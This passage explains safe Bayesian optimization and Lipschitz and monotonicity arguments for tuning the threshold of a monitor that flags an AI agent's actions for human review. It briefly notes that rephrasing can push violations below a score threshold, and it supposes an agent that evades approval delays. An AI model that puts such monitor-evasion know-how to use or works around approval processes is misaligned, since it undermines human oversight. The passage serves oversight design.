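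### A richer seed

A seed that contains more settings can support stronger guarantees. *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2020) compares its algorithm with the one by Sui and colleagues and with SafeOpt, the best-known safe optimization algorithm. Those two accept a seed of any size, even a single setting, but their guarantees need known Lipschitz constants and cover only the safely reachable set. The algorithm of Amani and colleagues needs no Lipschitz constant. Its average shortfall per round shrinks toward zero relative to the best setting whose margin is at least ε, on either side of any gap.

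The price is a seed rich enough to determine g everywhere. How rich depends on the *kernel*, the function in a Gaussian process that says how strongly the values at two settings are related. If the kernel makes g a polynomial of degree p in d thresholds, the seed must contain at least

(d + p)! / (d! × p!)

safe settings, chosen so that none of them is redundant. For a cubic in one threshold that is four, and for a cubic in three thresholds it is 20. Four points determine a cubic completely, including its shape beyond a gap that nobody has crossed, which is how the algorithm gets to the other side. The common squared-exponential kernel, which allows any smooth curve, needs on the order of (d + log(T/ε))ᵈ settings, where T is the number of rounds. With T = 500 and ε = 0.01, and ignoring a constant factor, this comes to about 12 for one threshold and 2,600 for three.

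The seed settings must also be far enough apart. The algorithm tries them at random in its first phase, whose length is inversely proportional to a measure of how well they are spread. For a straight line, seed settings of θ = 0 and 0.1 require a first phase about 23 times as long as settings of 0 and 0.5.

Amani and colleagues tested the three algorithms on simulated problems with 100 possible settings each. Their own algorithm did best with a large seed, because the other two could not reach the best setting. It did poorly with a small seed, and with an intermediate seed the algorithm by Sui and colleagues performed well against it.

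A company that has run its monitor at several thresholds over the years, and measured the miss rate at each, might have four well-spread safe settings. Most companies will have one, or two close together. A developer who already knew that θ = 0.5 was safe would have much less need to search. The guarantee across the gap comes entirely from the kernel. If the true g is not a cubic, four points near the start give little information about g on the far side.

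### When the seed expires

Any claim that a seed is safe applies to a particular system, and the system changes. If the developer retrains the agent, its violations may look less suspicious. If new users arrive, the mix of violations shifts toward kinds that reviewers are worse at spotting. An update to the monitor may lower every score by 0.1, so that a threshold of 0.4 now lets through what a threshold of 0.5 used to. A shift in scores doesn't affect θ = 0, since every action goes to a person whatever its score, but even that setting can become unsafe in a busy month, when reviewers have more actions to check.

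Many safe optimization methods would not detect that the starting setting is unsafe. In *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* (2025), as in the theory of SafeOpt, the safe set is defined so that it can never shrink. The practical version that Berkenkamp and colleagues flew on their quadrotor lets the set shrink but always keeps the starting setting in it, regardless of the measurements.

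If the developer can observe what has changed, they can treat it as a *context*, a condition that affects safety but the method does not choose. For a robot, this might be the battery level or the weather; for the monitor, the version of the agent or the length of the review queue. Berkenkamp and colleagues multiply two kernels, one for settings and one for contexts, so that a measurement carries over only to similar settings in similar contexts. Their safety guarantee then holds across all contexts, provided each context that arises has at least one setting known to be safe. The developer can meet this condition by knowing a safe setting for each context in advance, or by having the algorithm stop and ask an expert whenever it has none.

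The expert will probably have to supply the starting setting for a newly trained agent. Inferring it from the old version would require a kernel that encodes how similar the two versions are, and nobody has measured that yet. A company that retrains every month would therefore need the expert every month.

Some changes also come without warning. Holzapfel, Brunzema and Trimpe (2023), in *Event-Triggered Safe Bayesian Optimization on Quadcopters*, call safety guarantees under arbitrary change "an ill-posed problem", since some assumption about the change is always necessary. Their method compares each measurement with the model's prediction. If the two differ too much, the method discards its data, returns to a backup controller and starts exploring again. In a simulation where the quadcopter's inner controller changed partway through, a version of SafeOpt that kept searching crashed in all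 50 runs, while the new method never crashed. On real quadcopters, SafeOpt crashed in two of ten runs and the new method in none.

The safety proof assumes that the backup is safe under all conditions, that the method detects every change that matters, and that the setting in force when a change comes does not cause a failure before the method can react. A quadcopter gets a fresh measurement after each flight, so the exposure is short. The company with the monitor takes longer to detect a change. If the miss rate jumps from 3% to 6%, the expected number of misses in 200 planted cases rises from 6 to 12, which is barely enough to distinguish from chance, and by then four working days of real traffic have gone by. Detection is also weakest during the search, because the algorithm prefers settings where the model is uncertain, and a result there must be further from the model's prediction to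 indicate a change.

Li, Zagorowska and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel*, assume a known bound L(t) on how much any setting's safety margin can change from one time step to the next, instead of relying on detection. They subtract this bound from the margin at each step, so old measurements gradually count for less, and settings drop out of the safe set unless new measurements support them. With a probability that the developer chooses in advance, every setting in the safe set satisfies every safety limit at every time step. In addition to SafeOpt's assumptions, the method requires the bound L(t), a kernel that also describes how g varies over time, and a seed with a margin strictly above zero.

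In practice, this means the seed is known to be safe only for a limited time. If the company knows that a setting's margin is at least 3 points, and the miss rate can rise by at most half a point a week, the setting is safe for six weeks without a new measurement. If retraining produces a new version of the agent that could raise the miss rate by 8 points overnight, no setting is still known to be safe, because no margin in this example can exceed 5 points. The safe set is then empty, and the algorithm stops.

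Li and colleagues simulated a problem in which the starting setting became unsafe for part of the time. Their algorithm detected this, while SafeOpt continued to classify the setting as safe. In a simulated gas compressor station, their algorithm's safe sets contained 73.9% fewer unsafe settings than SafeOpt's, but covered 40% less of the truly safe region, and the total shortfall in performance was 74.9% larger. Their proof that the algorithm finds a nearly optimal setting applies only to periods when the problem stops changing. They acknowledge that Lipschitz constants are hard to estimate in practice, and offer a variant that builds its safe set from the model's confidence bounds alone.

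A simpler precaution is to return regularly to the seed. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) alternates between steps of SafeOpt and steps of the standard of care, the treatment patients would get anyway. It adds the outcomes of the standard-of-care steps to the data that calibrate its safety limits, and gives older data less weight. The company could likewise spend every second week at its seed and plant 200 cases there. It would then save reviewer time in only half the weeks, and it would still be assuming that the seed stays safe between visits.

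## Smoothness and monotonicity as grounds for trusting an untried setting

To leave the seed, the developer has to trust a setting that nobody has run, based on measurements at other settings. This is reasonable only if the safety margins at different settings are related. They might be related by smoothness, meaning that a small change in the threshold changes the risk only a little, or by monotonicity, meaning that a stricter threshold is never riskier than a looser one.

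### Two worlds with the same seed

Suppose the company's seed consists of θ = 0 and θ = 0.2, with miss rates of 0% and 1%. Every setting up to 0.5 might be safe, or every setting outside the seed might miss 40% of violations. Measurements at the seed would be the same in both cases. The company's method chooses the next setting using only those measurements and perhaps a random draw, so it leaves the seed with the same probability in both cases. A method that is certain to be safe in the second case therefore never leaves the seed in either. If the company accepts a 1% chance of running an unsafe setting, the method can leave the seed with a probability of at most 1%, even if every setting up to 0.5 is safe.

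*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015), which introduced SafeOpt, calls the problem without any assumptions "clearly a hopeless task". *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (Sridharan and Yoo, 2024) proves a general version, starting from a list of functions that the safety function might be. Suppose the learner knows the exact margin at every setting in some safe set, but for each setting outside it, at least one function on the list fits everything the learner knows and makes that setting unsafe. The learner can then never leave the set. If the best safe setting would save 400 more reviewer hours a week than any setting in the set, the company loses those 400 hours every week, however long it keeps measuring.

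Even a strong assumption is useless if the settings initially known to be safe are uninformative. In an example from Sridharan and Yoo, the learner knows that the safety function is linear, but the only setting it knows to be safe is zero, where all the candidate functions have the same value. However many times it measures there, it cannot learn how steep the function is.

There is a way around the argument if the limit applies to an average over all traffic instead of to each setting. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, describe a group of methods that assume a limit on how bad any single round can be and a fallback with a known amount of slack. Together these let a learner explore with some known probability. In the company's case, θ = 0.2 misses 1% and no setting can miss more than 100%. It could therefore run any untried setting on 4% of the traffic, chosen at random,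 and the average miss rate would be at most

0.96 × 1% + 0.04 × 100% = 4.96%.

This approach does not need smoothness, but it drops the requirement that every setting be safe. It also treats all misses as equal, which describes oversight poorly if one miss could be catastrophic.

### Prior probabilities

If the company gives the second world a probability of 1%, leaving the seed is 99% safe, which may be good enough. But that 1%, like smoothness, is a belief about settings nobody has run. The measurements are equally likely in both worlds, so Bayes' rule leaves the figure at 1% even after a million planted cases.

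The prior also has to connect the settings to each other. If each untried setting has an independent 1% chance of being unsafe, a good result at one setting gives no information about the next, and a company that tries 70 of them has about an even chance of running at least one unsafe setting. The risk per trial falls only if the prior makes neighboring settings likely to have similar margins. Such a prior is a smoothness assumption stated in probabilities, which the kernel of a Gaussian process usually provides.

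Liaw and Plaut show how little an even prior can help. In their problem, an agent receives an input each round and either acts on it or abstains, which earns nothing. They give equal probability to a good world, where acting earns 1 on every input, and a bad world, where acting earns 1 on a familiar input but the reward falls by L for each unit of distance from it. Suppose there are T rounds and every input lies at distance T. Acting even once loses LT − 1 in the bad world compared with abstaining, or (LT − 1)/2 on average across the two worlds. Never acting forgoes T in the good world, or T/2 on average. With L = 1 and T = 1,000, the average loss is about 500 either way. No algorithm can keep the loss from growing in proportion to T.

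Both of these worlds are smooth, with the same limit L on how fast rewards can change, but the inputs are too far from anything familiar for that limit to help.

### The Lipschitz condition and the step it allows

The safety function g is *Lipschitz continuous* with constant L if, for every pair of settings θ and θ′,

|g(θ) − g(θ′)| ≤ L × |θ − θ′|.

As in the definition of the safely reachable set, if the margin measured at a setting is y, with an error of at most E, then every setting within a distance of (y − E)/L is safe, where L is the most the margin can change per unit of distance. Fiedler and colleagues build a search algorithm on this rule and prove by induction that it never tries an unsafe setting. The seed is safe, and the algorithm tries another setting only after a measurement at an earlier safe setting has shown it to be safe. If L and E are correct, safety is certain rather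 than probable.

For the company with the monitor, let L = 0.2, so that raising θ by 0.1 raises the miss rate by at most 2 percentage points. Let E = 0.01, or one point. Starting from θ = 0, the company always moves as far as the rule allows:

| θ | Measured miss rate | Margin y (points) | y − E (points) | Step | Next θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 5.0 | 4.0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.20 | 1% | 4.0 | 3.0 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
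| 0.35 | 2.5% | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.075 | 0.425 |
| 0.425 | 3.5% | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.45 |
| 0.45 | 3.8% | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| 0.46 | 4% | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | none |

The steps shrink because each one is proportional to the remaining margin and uses up some of it. Between 0.20 and 0.35, the miss rate rose at half the maximum rate L, so that step used half of the three-point margin.

The search stops at 0.46 because a measured rate of 4% could be a true rate of 5%, which would put 0.46 exactly at the limit. If the measurement is perfect, every setting up to at least 0.51 is safe, but the company cannot know that. According to Sui and colleagues, an algorithm that learns the function only to within a given error cannot establish that any setting beyond this kind of stopping point is safe. To go further, the company would have to measure more accurately. With an error of half a percentage point,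 it could continue until the measured rate reached 4.5%, but it would need about four times as many planted cases.

The walk's six measurements already take about 35 weeks at 1,475 planted cases each. That is the number needed to keep the error within one percentage point 95% of the time, but the proof requires E to hold every time. For only a one-in-a-thousand chance of underestimating a 4% miss rate by more than a point, the company would need about 3,700 cases per measurement.

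It can recover some of this time at the strict end because, as Fiedler and colleagues note, their argument still works if the error bound differs from setting to setting. If 1,475 cases at θ = 0 produce no miss, the 3/n rule puts the true miss rate below about 0.2%, so the first step could be 0.24 instead of 0.20.

### Where L comes from

The rule is only as reliable as L, and the developer can't get a safe value of L from the search itself. After three measurements, the steepest slope the developer has seen is 0.1, between θ = 0.20 and 0.35. If the developer used that as L, the rule would allow a jump from 0.35 to 0.50, well past where the careful walk stopped. If the true miss rate at 0.46 is 5%, the setting of 0.50 is unsafe.

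L limits the slope everywhere, including at settings nobody has measured, so measurements can establish a minimum for L but never a maximum. *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) therefore constructs only a lower confidence bound for L. It suggests that this bound can serve as an estimate, and that a looser confidence level makes an overestimate more likely. For safe search, Fiedler and colleagues reject such estimates because the measurements behind them would already have to be safe. They want L to come from prior knowledge of how sensitive the system is.

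A developer who is unsure of L can choose a large value. This does not change where the company's search ends, because the margin still runs out when the measured miss rate reaches 4%. But doubling L halves the step the rule allows from any given margin, so the search takes more steps, and each one requires another round of planted cases.

### L as a property of suspicion scores

For a monitor acting alone, L has a concrete meaning. Suppose the monitor blocks every action that scores θ or more, with no human reviewer, and the stream of violations stays the same. The miss rate is then

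r(θ) = P(score < θ),

which is the cumulative distribution of the violations' scores. Its slope at any θ is the density of scores there, so L is the greatest density. If the density at 0.40 is 0.2, about 0.2% of violations score between 0.40 and 0.41, and moving the threshold across that interval lets them all through. Adding a reviewer who catches some of the violations makes the slope gentler, provided the reviewer's habits don't depend on θ.

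An L of 0.2 can't hold over the whole range, because the miss rate of a monitor acting alone climbs from 0% at θ = 0 to nearly 100% near θ = 1, so the slope averages about 1. A good monitor gives most violations high scores, so the density of violations is low at the strict end and very high further up. If half of all violations score between 0.85 and 0.95, the density there is about 5. A company that used L = 5 everywhere would take a first step of 0.008 and need more than a hundred measurements to reach 0.425, which would take about 12 years at six weeks each. It can use 0.2 only if it has grounds to think the slope stays that low up to the next setting it wants to try.

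The monitor's scores can provide grounds for trusting an untried threshold. The company can run a few thousand planted violations through the monitor without changing any live threshold, and plot how many score in each interval. If the monitor acted alone, this plot would give the miss rate at every θ. The company needs live trials only because reviewers are also involved.

The curve also applies only to one stream of violations. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a program that adjusted harmful prompts to lower their moderation score. With Llama 3.1, a single adjustment typically took the score far below the usual cutoff of 0.1, which suggests that scores change steeply near the boundary. An agent that starts to phrase its actions slightly differently might therefore move many of its violations across θ.

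### Jumps and staircases

Suppose the monitor has a built-in rule that gives every upload to an unfamiliar address a score of exactly 0.30, and a tenth of the agent's violations are such uploads. The monitor stops all of them at θ = 0.300 but none at θ = 0.301, so the miss rate jumps by 10 percentage points. L would have to be at least 100 to cover that move, and larger still for smaller moves across 0.30, so no finite L works. The walk in the table goes straight from 0.20 to 0.35, so it would land on a miss rate above 10% even though every earlier measurement was accurate.

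Fiedler and colleagues note that their proof also works under a weaker condition, in which a continuous function of distance limits how far g can fall. That limit must shrink to zero as the distance does, so a jump in g violates the weaker condition too.

Language models often produce such clusters. *Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim et al., 2026) tested models as graders of answer quality on various numerical scales. On a continuous scale from 1.0 to 2.0, GPT-5-mini gave a score of exactly 2.0 in 82.1% of 2,284 evaluations. A continuous scale therefore doesn't guarantee continuous scores, though a monitor that looks for harm rather than quality may cluster at other values. Changing the scale also changed the judgments. With the same answers and criteria, 14.2% of scores differed by more than 10 points out of 100 from those on a 0-to-5 scale. A company that rewrites its monitor's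 scoring instructions should therefore assume that its old value of L no longer applies.

Safety classifiers provide more direct evidence. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) examined a classifier that writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict, and found that 99.8% of its scores were at zero or one. Nearly every threshold in between gives the same result, so there is almost nothing to tune. A classifier that skips the reasoning gave smoother scores and was slightly better at recognizing harmful responses, but worse at recognizing harmful requests.

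If the monitor is a language model that gives only whole-number scores from 1 to 10, the miss rate can change only when the threshold crosses a whole number. Thresholds of 4.2 and 4.9 have the same effect, because both let a 4 through and stop a 5. Raising the threshold by one adds every violation with a particular score to the misses.

Suppose 0.3% of violations score 1, 0.5% score 2, 0.7% score 3, 1% score 4, 1.5% score 5, 3% score 6 and 8% score 7. A threshold of 6 then misses 4% of violations, which is within the 5% limit, while a threshold of 7 misses 7%. The company knows only that no score below 7 accounts for more than 3% of violations, and that its measured miss rates are accurate to within one percentage point. At a threshold of 4, it measures a miss rate of 1.5%, which is 3.5 points below the limit, or 2.5 after allowing for measurement error. Raising the threshold to 5 could add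 3 points, and the company can't raise it by half a step, so it has to stop at 4, two steps short of the best setting.

The miss rate can rise very unevenly as the threshold increases. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), where models graded solutions to research-level mathematics from 1 to 10, OpenAI's open-weight models used much of the scale, while Alibaba's Qwen models gave scores mostly near 10. If a monitor scored violations as the Qwen models scored solutions, the miss rate would stay low at nearly every threshold and then rise steeply at the top. Model scores are also unstable. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had models rate each response ten times, and at least 20% of the ratings differed from the most common one.

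A finer score can partly fix this. A language model assigns a probability to each possible score, and the usual method keeps only the most likely one. *TrustJudge* (2025) instead averages the scores, weighted by their probabilities. If a monitor puts 60% on a score of 3 and 40% on 4, the average is 3.4. If it puts 90% on 3 and 10% on 2, the average is 2.9. The usual method reports 3 in both cases, so no threshold could separate them. Averaging helps less when the model is nearly certain, because the average is close to a whole number.

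Other systems produce fine-grained scores from the start. *FlexGuard* (2026) describes a moderation model that rates risk from 0 to 100, with suggested thresholds of 20 for strict, 40 for moderate and 60 for loose enforcement. On the company's scale, moving from strict to moderate raises θ by 0.2, which could add 4 percentage points to the miss rate even if L is only 0.2.

### Monotonicity

Monotonicity is the assumption that if θ < θ′, then r(θ) ≤ r(θ′). This always holds for a monitor acting alone on a fixed stream of violations, because raising the threshold never lets fewer of them through. It holds even when r jumps or rises in steps, where the Lipschitz condition fails.

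If the miss rate is monotonic and the company knows that θ = 0.46 is safe, it also knows, without further measurements, that every stricter setting is safe. Monotonicity also means that a single boundary separates the safe settings from the unsafe ones. But it doesn't show that 0.47 is safe. A monotonic miss rate of 4% at 0.46 could rise to either 4.1% or 60% at 0.47. The argument about two worlds applies again, and only a limit on how fast the miss rate can rise would rule out the jump to 60%.

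Losalka and Scarlett (2024), in *No-Regret Algorithms for Safe Bayesian Optimization with Monotonicity Constraints*, combine monotonicity with a Gaussian process. In their problem, each trial has one variable for which more is always riskier, such as the dose of a toxic drug, and other variables that can have any effect. For the company, the first would be θ, and the second could be a choice among several monitors. They assume that the lowest value of the risky variable is safe whatever the others are. In each round, their algorithm does the following:

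1. For each monitor, it finds the loosest θ at which even a pessimistic estimate of the miss rate is within the limit.
2. It drops any monitor that could not beat the best known setting even on optimistic estimates.
3. For the remaining monitors, it considers testing the loosest setting from step 1 if a still looser one might beat the best known setting. It also considers the safe setting that looks most useful on an optimistic estimate.
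4. It tries whichever of these settings it is most uncertain about.

The second step uses two known rates per unit of θ. M is the most that usefulness can grow, and m is the least that the miss rate can grow. Suppose one monitor's miss rate is at least 4% at the loosest θ the algorithm trusts, and m is 0.05. The miss rate must then reach 5% within another 0.2 of θ. If M is 800 reviewer hours a week, loosening θ that far can save at most 160 more hours a week. If another monitor is already known to save 200 hours more than this one, the algorithm can stop testing the weaker one. Ordinary SafeOpt has no such information about settings past the limit, so it keeps exploring.

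Losalka and Scarlett measure success by *regret*, the total shortfall in usefulness compared with choosing the best safe setting every time. Up to a constant factor, they prove that after T rounds, with high probability,

regret ≤ (1 + M/m) × b × √(T × γ).

Here b is the scaling factor that widens the confidence bounds, and γ is how much T measurements can reveal about the unknown functions. Each is the larger of its values for usefulness and risk. With the common squared-exponential kernel, b and γ grow so slowly that the average regret per round shrinks toward zero. Regret is measured against the best safe setting overall, not just the best one reachable from a seed, which is possible because each monitor's safe settings form an unbroken range starting at θ = 0.

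Step 1, which allows the algorithm to loosen θ, depends on the Gaussian process. The proof requires monotonicity and known upper limits on how complicated both functions are. Monotonicity mostly lets the algorithm skip trials that could not improve the result.

The bound also gets worse as m approaches zero, and no algorithm can avoid this. Suppose the miss rate is 4.99% at every θ from 0.3 to 0.8. All of these settings are safe, but the company would need about 18 million planted cases to distinguish 4.99% from 5%. Until it had them, it could not tell whether the limit lay at 0.3 or at 0.8.

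Losalka and Scarlett tested the algorithm on a simulated trial of two drugs, in which toxicity rises with both doses but the benefit peaks in between. It never chose an unsafe dose, and its average regret kept falling over 80 rounds. A version of SafeOpt kept testing poor doses near the safety limit. The researchers calculated M and m from the true functions, which a company would not know. They also fixed b at 3, because the theoretical values tend to be overly cautious.

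Monotonicity can fail when the threshold changes how reviewers or the agent behave. Reviewers who must check everything may miss more than reviewers with fewer alerts, so θ = 0 can be riskier than a looser setting. The agent's behavior can have a similar effect. Suppose one action in 100,000 is a violation and θ = 0.35 misses 2.5% of violations, which gives 2.5 failures in 10 million actions. At θ = 0.20 the miss rate is only 1%, but waiting for approval delays so much of the agent's ordinary work that it looks for ways around the process, and violations become three times as common. That gives three failures in 10 million actions, so the stricter threshold leads to more failures even though the miss rate is still monotonic.

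This matters most in an emergency, when a company will probably tighten θ at once and assume that doing so can't hurt.

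## How safe Bayesian optimization expands the set of allowed settings

The Lipschitz rule needs a hard limit on how fast the safety margin can change. Safe Bayesian optimization usually makes a softer assumption, that nearby settings probably have similar margins, and expresses it with a Gaussian process. The method then allows a setting if its estimated margin is at least b standard deviations above zero.

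### Gaussian processes

Suppose the company has measured nothing yet and uses a bell curve to describe the margin it expects at one setting. The curve centers on 0 and has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, so the company believes there is about a 68% chance that the margin is between −3 and 3 points. Statisticians call this starting belief a *prior*. A Gaussian process gives every setting a bell curve and specifies how strongly the margins at any two settings are correlated.

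The kernel provides these connections. The squared-exponential kernel, one of the most common, is

k(θ, θ′) = s² × exp(−(θ − θ′)² / (2ℓ²)),

where s is the prior standard deviation and ℓ is the *length-scale*, which determines how quickly the connection fades with distance. With ℓ = 0.2, the margins at two settings 0.1 apart have a correlation of 0.88. At a distance of 0.2 the correlation is 0.61, and at 0.4 it is 0.14.

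The kernel also determines how steep g is likely to be. Here the slope of g has a standard deviation of s/ℓ = 15 points per unit of θ, or 1.5 points per 0.1. As Berkenkamp and colleagues note, the Lipschitz constant that holds with high probability depends on s/ℓ.

Measurements then update the estimate and the uncertainty at every setting. Let y be the list of measured margins and σ the standard deviation of the measurement noise. K is the table of kernel values between the measured settings, **k** is the list of kernel values between those settings and θ, and I is the identity matrix. The updated values are

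estimate(θ) = **k**ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

variance(θ) = s² − **k**ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ **k**.

The estimate is a weighted sum of the measured margins. The matrix inverse accounts for overlap, so two measurements at nearly the same setting count for less than two at different ones. The variance starts at s² and falls by the amount the measurements explain.

The variance depends only on where the company measured, because its formula does not include the measured values y. A result far from the prediction therefore narrows the standard deviations as much as an expected result would.

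### One measurement, worked by hand

The company runs θ = 0 and measures a margin of 5 points. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, about what 1,475 planted cases give at a miss rate of 4%. With a single measurement, the matrix is just the number s² + σ² = 9.25, and the formulas become

estimate(θ) = 5 × k(θ, 0) / 9.25

variance(θ) = 9 − k(θ, 0)² / 9.25.

At θ = 0.10, the kernel value is 9 × exp(−0.125) ≈ 7.94. The estimate is therefore 4.29 points and the variance 2.18, which makes the standard deviation 1.477. With b = 2, the lower confidence bound is

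4.29 − 2 × 1.477 ≈ 1.34 points.

This is above zero, so the company may run 0.10 next. At θ = 0.15, the estimate is still well above zero at 3.67 points, but the standard deviation has grown to 2.00. The bound is therefore −0.33, so the company may not run 0.15.

Other assumptions lead to other permissions:

| Kernel | Length-scale | b | Bound at 0.10 | Bound at 0.15 | Loosest allowed θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
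| Squared-exponential | 0.2 | 2 | 1.34 | −0.33 | 0.14 |
| Squared-exponential | 0.2 | 3 | −0.14 | −2.34 | 0.097 |
| Squared-exponential | 0.4 | 2 | 2.96 | 2.17 | 0.28 |
| Matérn 3/2 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.02 | −1.66 | 0.10 |

The Matérn 3/2 kernel in the last row allows more jagged functions than the squared-exponential kernel does. It is the most common choice in safe Bayesian optimization, usually with short length-scales, according to *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field.

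Every row uses the same measurement, so doubling the length-scale doubles the distance the company may move without teaching it anything new about its monitor. More planted cases would not have the same effect. With the original length-scale, even a perfect measurement at θ = 0 would leave the bound for θ = 0.15 at −0.16. The company may run 0.15 only because it assumes that g is smooth. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) explicitly relies on this assumption. With the right length-scale, each new sample extends the safe set much as it would with a Lipschitz constant.

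The example's prior also describes the monitor poorly at loose settings. Near θ = 1, almost every violation gets through, so the margin is about −95 points, more than 30 prior standard deviations below zero. The company should exclude such settings before the search starts. The model also does not account for the fact that a miss rate cannot be negative, so its upper bound on the margin at 0.10 is 7.2 points, although no margin in this example can exceed 5.

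### SafeOpt, step by step

A list of allowed settings does not tell the company which one to try. SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, chooses each trial either to find a better setting or to make more settings available. Berkenkamp and colleagues extended it to several safety limits that are separate from usefulness. Each round has five steps:

1. *Bounds.* For every setting, the algorithm computes a confidence interval for usefulness and for each safety margin. Each interval extends b standard deviations to either side of the estimate.
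2. *Safe set.* It keeps the settings that satisfy every limit even in the worst case. The theoretical version takes the lower bound at a setting already in the safe set and subtracts L times the distance to the new one. The practical version looks only at the lower bound at the new setting itself, as in the example.
3. *Possible best settings.* Within the safe set, it marks every setting whose upper bound on usefulness is at least as high as the best lower bound.
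4. *Settings that could enlarge the safe set.* It also marks every safe setting where a margin as good as the upper bound would allow at least one further setting.
5. *Choice.* Among all marked settings, it runs the one with the widest confidence interval, measures usefulness and safety there, and updates the model.

If the developer has to stop at some point, the algorithm recommends the safe setting with the highest lower bound on usefulness.

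In step 3, for example, suppose one safe setting saves between 50 and 150 reviewer hours a week, a second between 120 and 260, and a third between 200 and 300. The highest lower bound is 200 hours. The first setting drops out because it saves at most 150 hours and so cannot be the best, but the second stays in because it might save as many as 260.

Step 4 is needed because a setting of little use can lie next to a valuable one. Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with a simpler method that always runs the safe setting with the highest upper bound on usefulness. That method sometimes got stuck because it never measured the unpromising settings at the edge of the safe set, and so never reached the settings beyond them.

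When there are several limits, a setting is excluded if its lower bound is below zero for any of them. For example, if the company also limits how long the agent's harmless actions may wait for approval, a setting with a lower bound of 3 points on missed violations but −0.1 minutes on waiting time stays out of the safe set.

For the company's single threshold, usefulness rises with θ, so steps 3 and 4 both lead to the loosest allowed setting. Suppose it considers only multiples of 0.05, keeps the length-scale of 0.2 and b = 2, and happens to measure the true margin each time:

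| Run | θ | Measured margin (points) | Loosest θ allowed afterwards | Lower bound there | Lower bound 0.05 further |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5.0 | 0.10 | 1.34 | −0.33 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 4.5 | 0.20 | 0.85 | −0.84 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 4.0 | 0.30 | 0.50 | −0.97 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 3.0 | 0.35 | 1.01 | −0.33 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 2.5 | 0.40 | 0.56 | −0.80 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 1.8 | 0.40 | 1.04 | −0.13 |
| 7 | 0.40 | 1.8 | 0.45 | 0.07 | −1.29 |

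The sixth run adds no new setting. The margin at 0.40 is now fairly small, and one measurement there leaves too much doubt about 0.45. The company therefore measures 0.40 again, which narrows the interval just enough to allow 0.45. Sui and colleagues describe such delays as typical, since the safe set may stay the same for several rounds until enough evidence has built up.

At six weeks per measurement, the seven runs take 42 weeks. The Lipschitz walk, with L = 0.2, allowed θ = 0.45 after four measurements. It limited the rise in the miss rate to 2 points per 0.1 of θ, whereas a slope two standard deviations from the Gaussian process's prior mean is 3 points per 0.1. The Gaussian process's estimates also return toward zero farther from the data. With a length-scale of 0.4, the Gaussian process would have allowed θ = 0.25 after the first run.

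### What the theorem guarantees

Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that their version of SafeOpt is safe and eventually finds a good setting. The proof needs all of the following assumptions:

- The developer chooses from a finite list of settings.
- The seed contains at least one setting, and every setting in it satisfies every limit.
- Usefulness and every safety function change no faster than a known Lipschitz constant L allows.
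- The functions have an RKHS norm of at most B, and the developer knows B.
- Measurement errors average out to zero, and large errors are about as rare as under a bell curve with standard deviation σ, or rarer.
- In each round, the developer sets b = B + 4σ√(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)), where γ is the most that the measurements so far could have revealed about the functions and δ is the accepted probability that the guarantee fails.

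The *RKHS norm* measures how complicated a function is relative to the kernel. One can picture the function as a sum of bumps shaped like the kernel. A gentle function needs only a few low bumps, while a cliff needs tall ones that nearly cancel out. With the company's kernel, the simplest function with a margin of 5 points at θ = 0 has a norm of about 1.7. If the margin must also fall to −5 points by θ = 0.05, the norm is at least 13.4. A developer who sets B = 5 therefore assumes that no such cliff exists.

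Under these assumptions, two things hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. Every setting that the algorithm runs satisfies every limit, for as long as the search lasts. And after a finite number of rounds, the setting it recommends is at most ε less useful than the best setting in the safely reachable set, where the developer chooses ε. The number of rounds n is large enough once

n / (b² × γ) ≥ C × (N + 1) / ε².

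Here γ covers the measurements from all n rounds, and C depends on the noise. N is the number of settings the developer could reach safely if every measurement were exact.

The safety half of the proof relies on every confidence interval containing the true value in every round, which happens with probability at least 1 − δ. Any setting whose lower bound is at least zero is then safe, and the Lipschitz constant extends this guarantee to its neighbors.

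The other half is an argument about information. While the safe set stays the same, each run reduces the uncertainty at the most uncertain marked setting. For common kernels, γ grows more slowly than the number of runs, so the intervals at the marked settings must eventually become narrower than ε. By then, either a new setting has qualified or the algorithm has found every setting it can reach.

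Berkenkamp and colleagues point out that the theorem allows an adversary to choose the functions, as long as their norm is at most B, so g need not be drawn from a Gaussian process. The probability δ therefore accounts only for unlucky measurement noise. If the true norm exceeds B, the guarantee does not apply, however small δ is.

Nor does the theorem promise the best safe setting overall. An algorithm that stops at the edge of an unsafe gap fulfills it completely.

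The theorem's bound on the number of search rounds can be very large. Halving ε multiplies it by at least four, and it also grows with N, the number of reachable settings. One threshold with 20 reachable values gives an N of 20. Three such thresholds can give an N as high as 8,000, which makes the bound about 400 times larger. Real searches usually finish much sooner because one measurement provides information about many settings, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

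Most users also don't follow the theorem exactly. Berkenkamp and colleagues found L hard to specify, so their experiments used the practical version of the safe set. They prove that this version is still safe with probability at least 1 − δ, but not that it explores everything within reach. They also fixed b at 2 because the theoretical value can be too cautious for experiments. They explain that a constant b roughly limits the risk in each run, not the risk over the whole search. If the model is right, a setting whose lower bound is exactly zero has a 2.3% chance of being unsafe. Thirty independent runs at such settings would have about a 50% chance of including at least one unsafe run.

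### Film ratings, spinal cords and quadrotors

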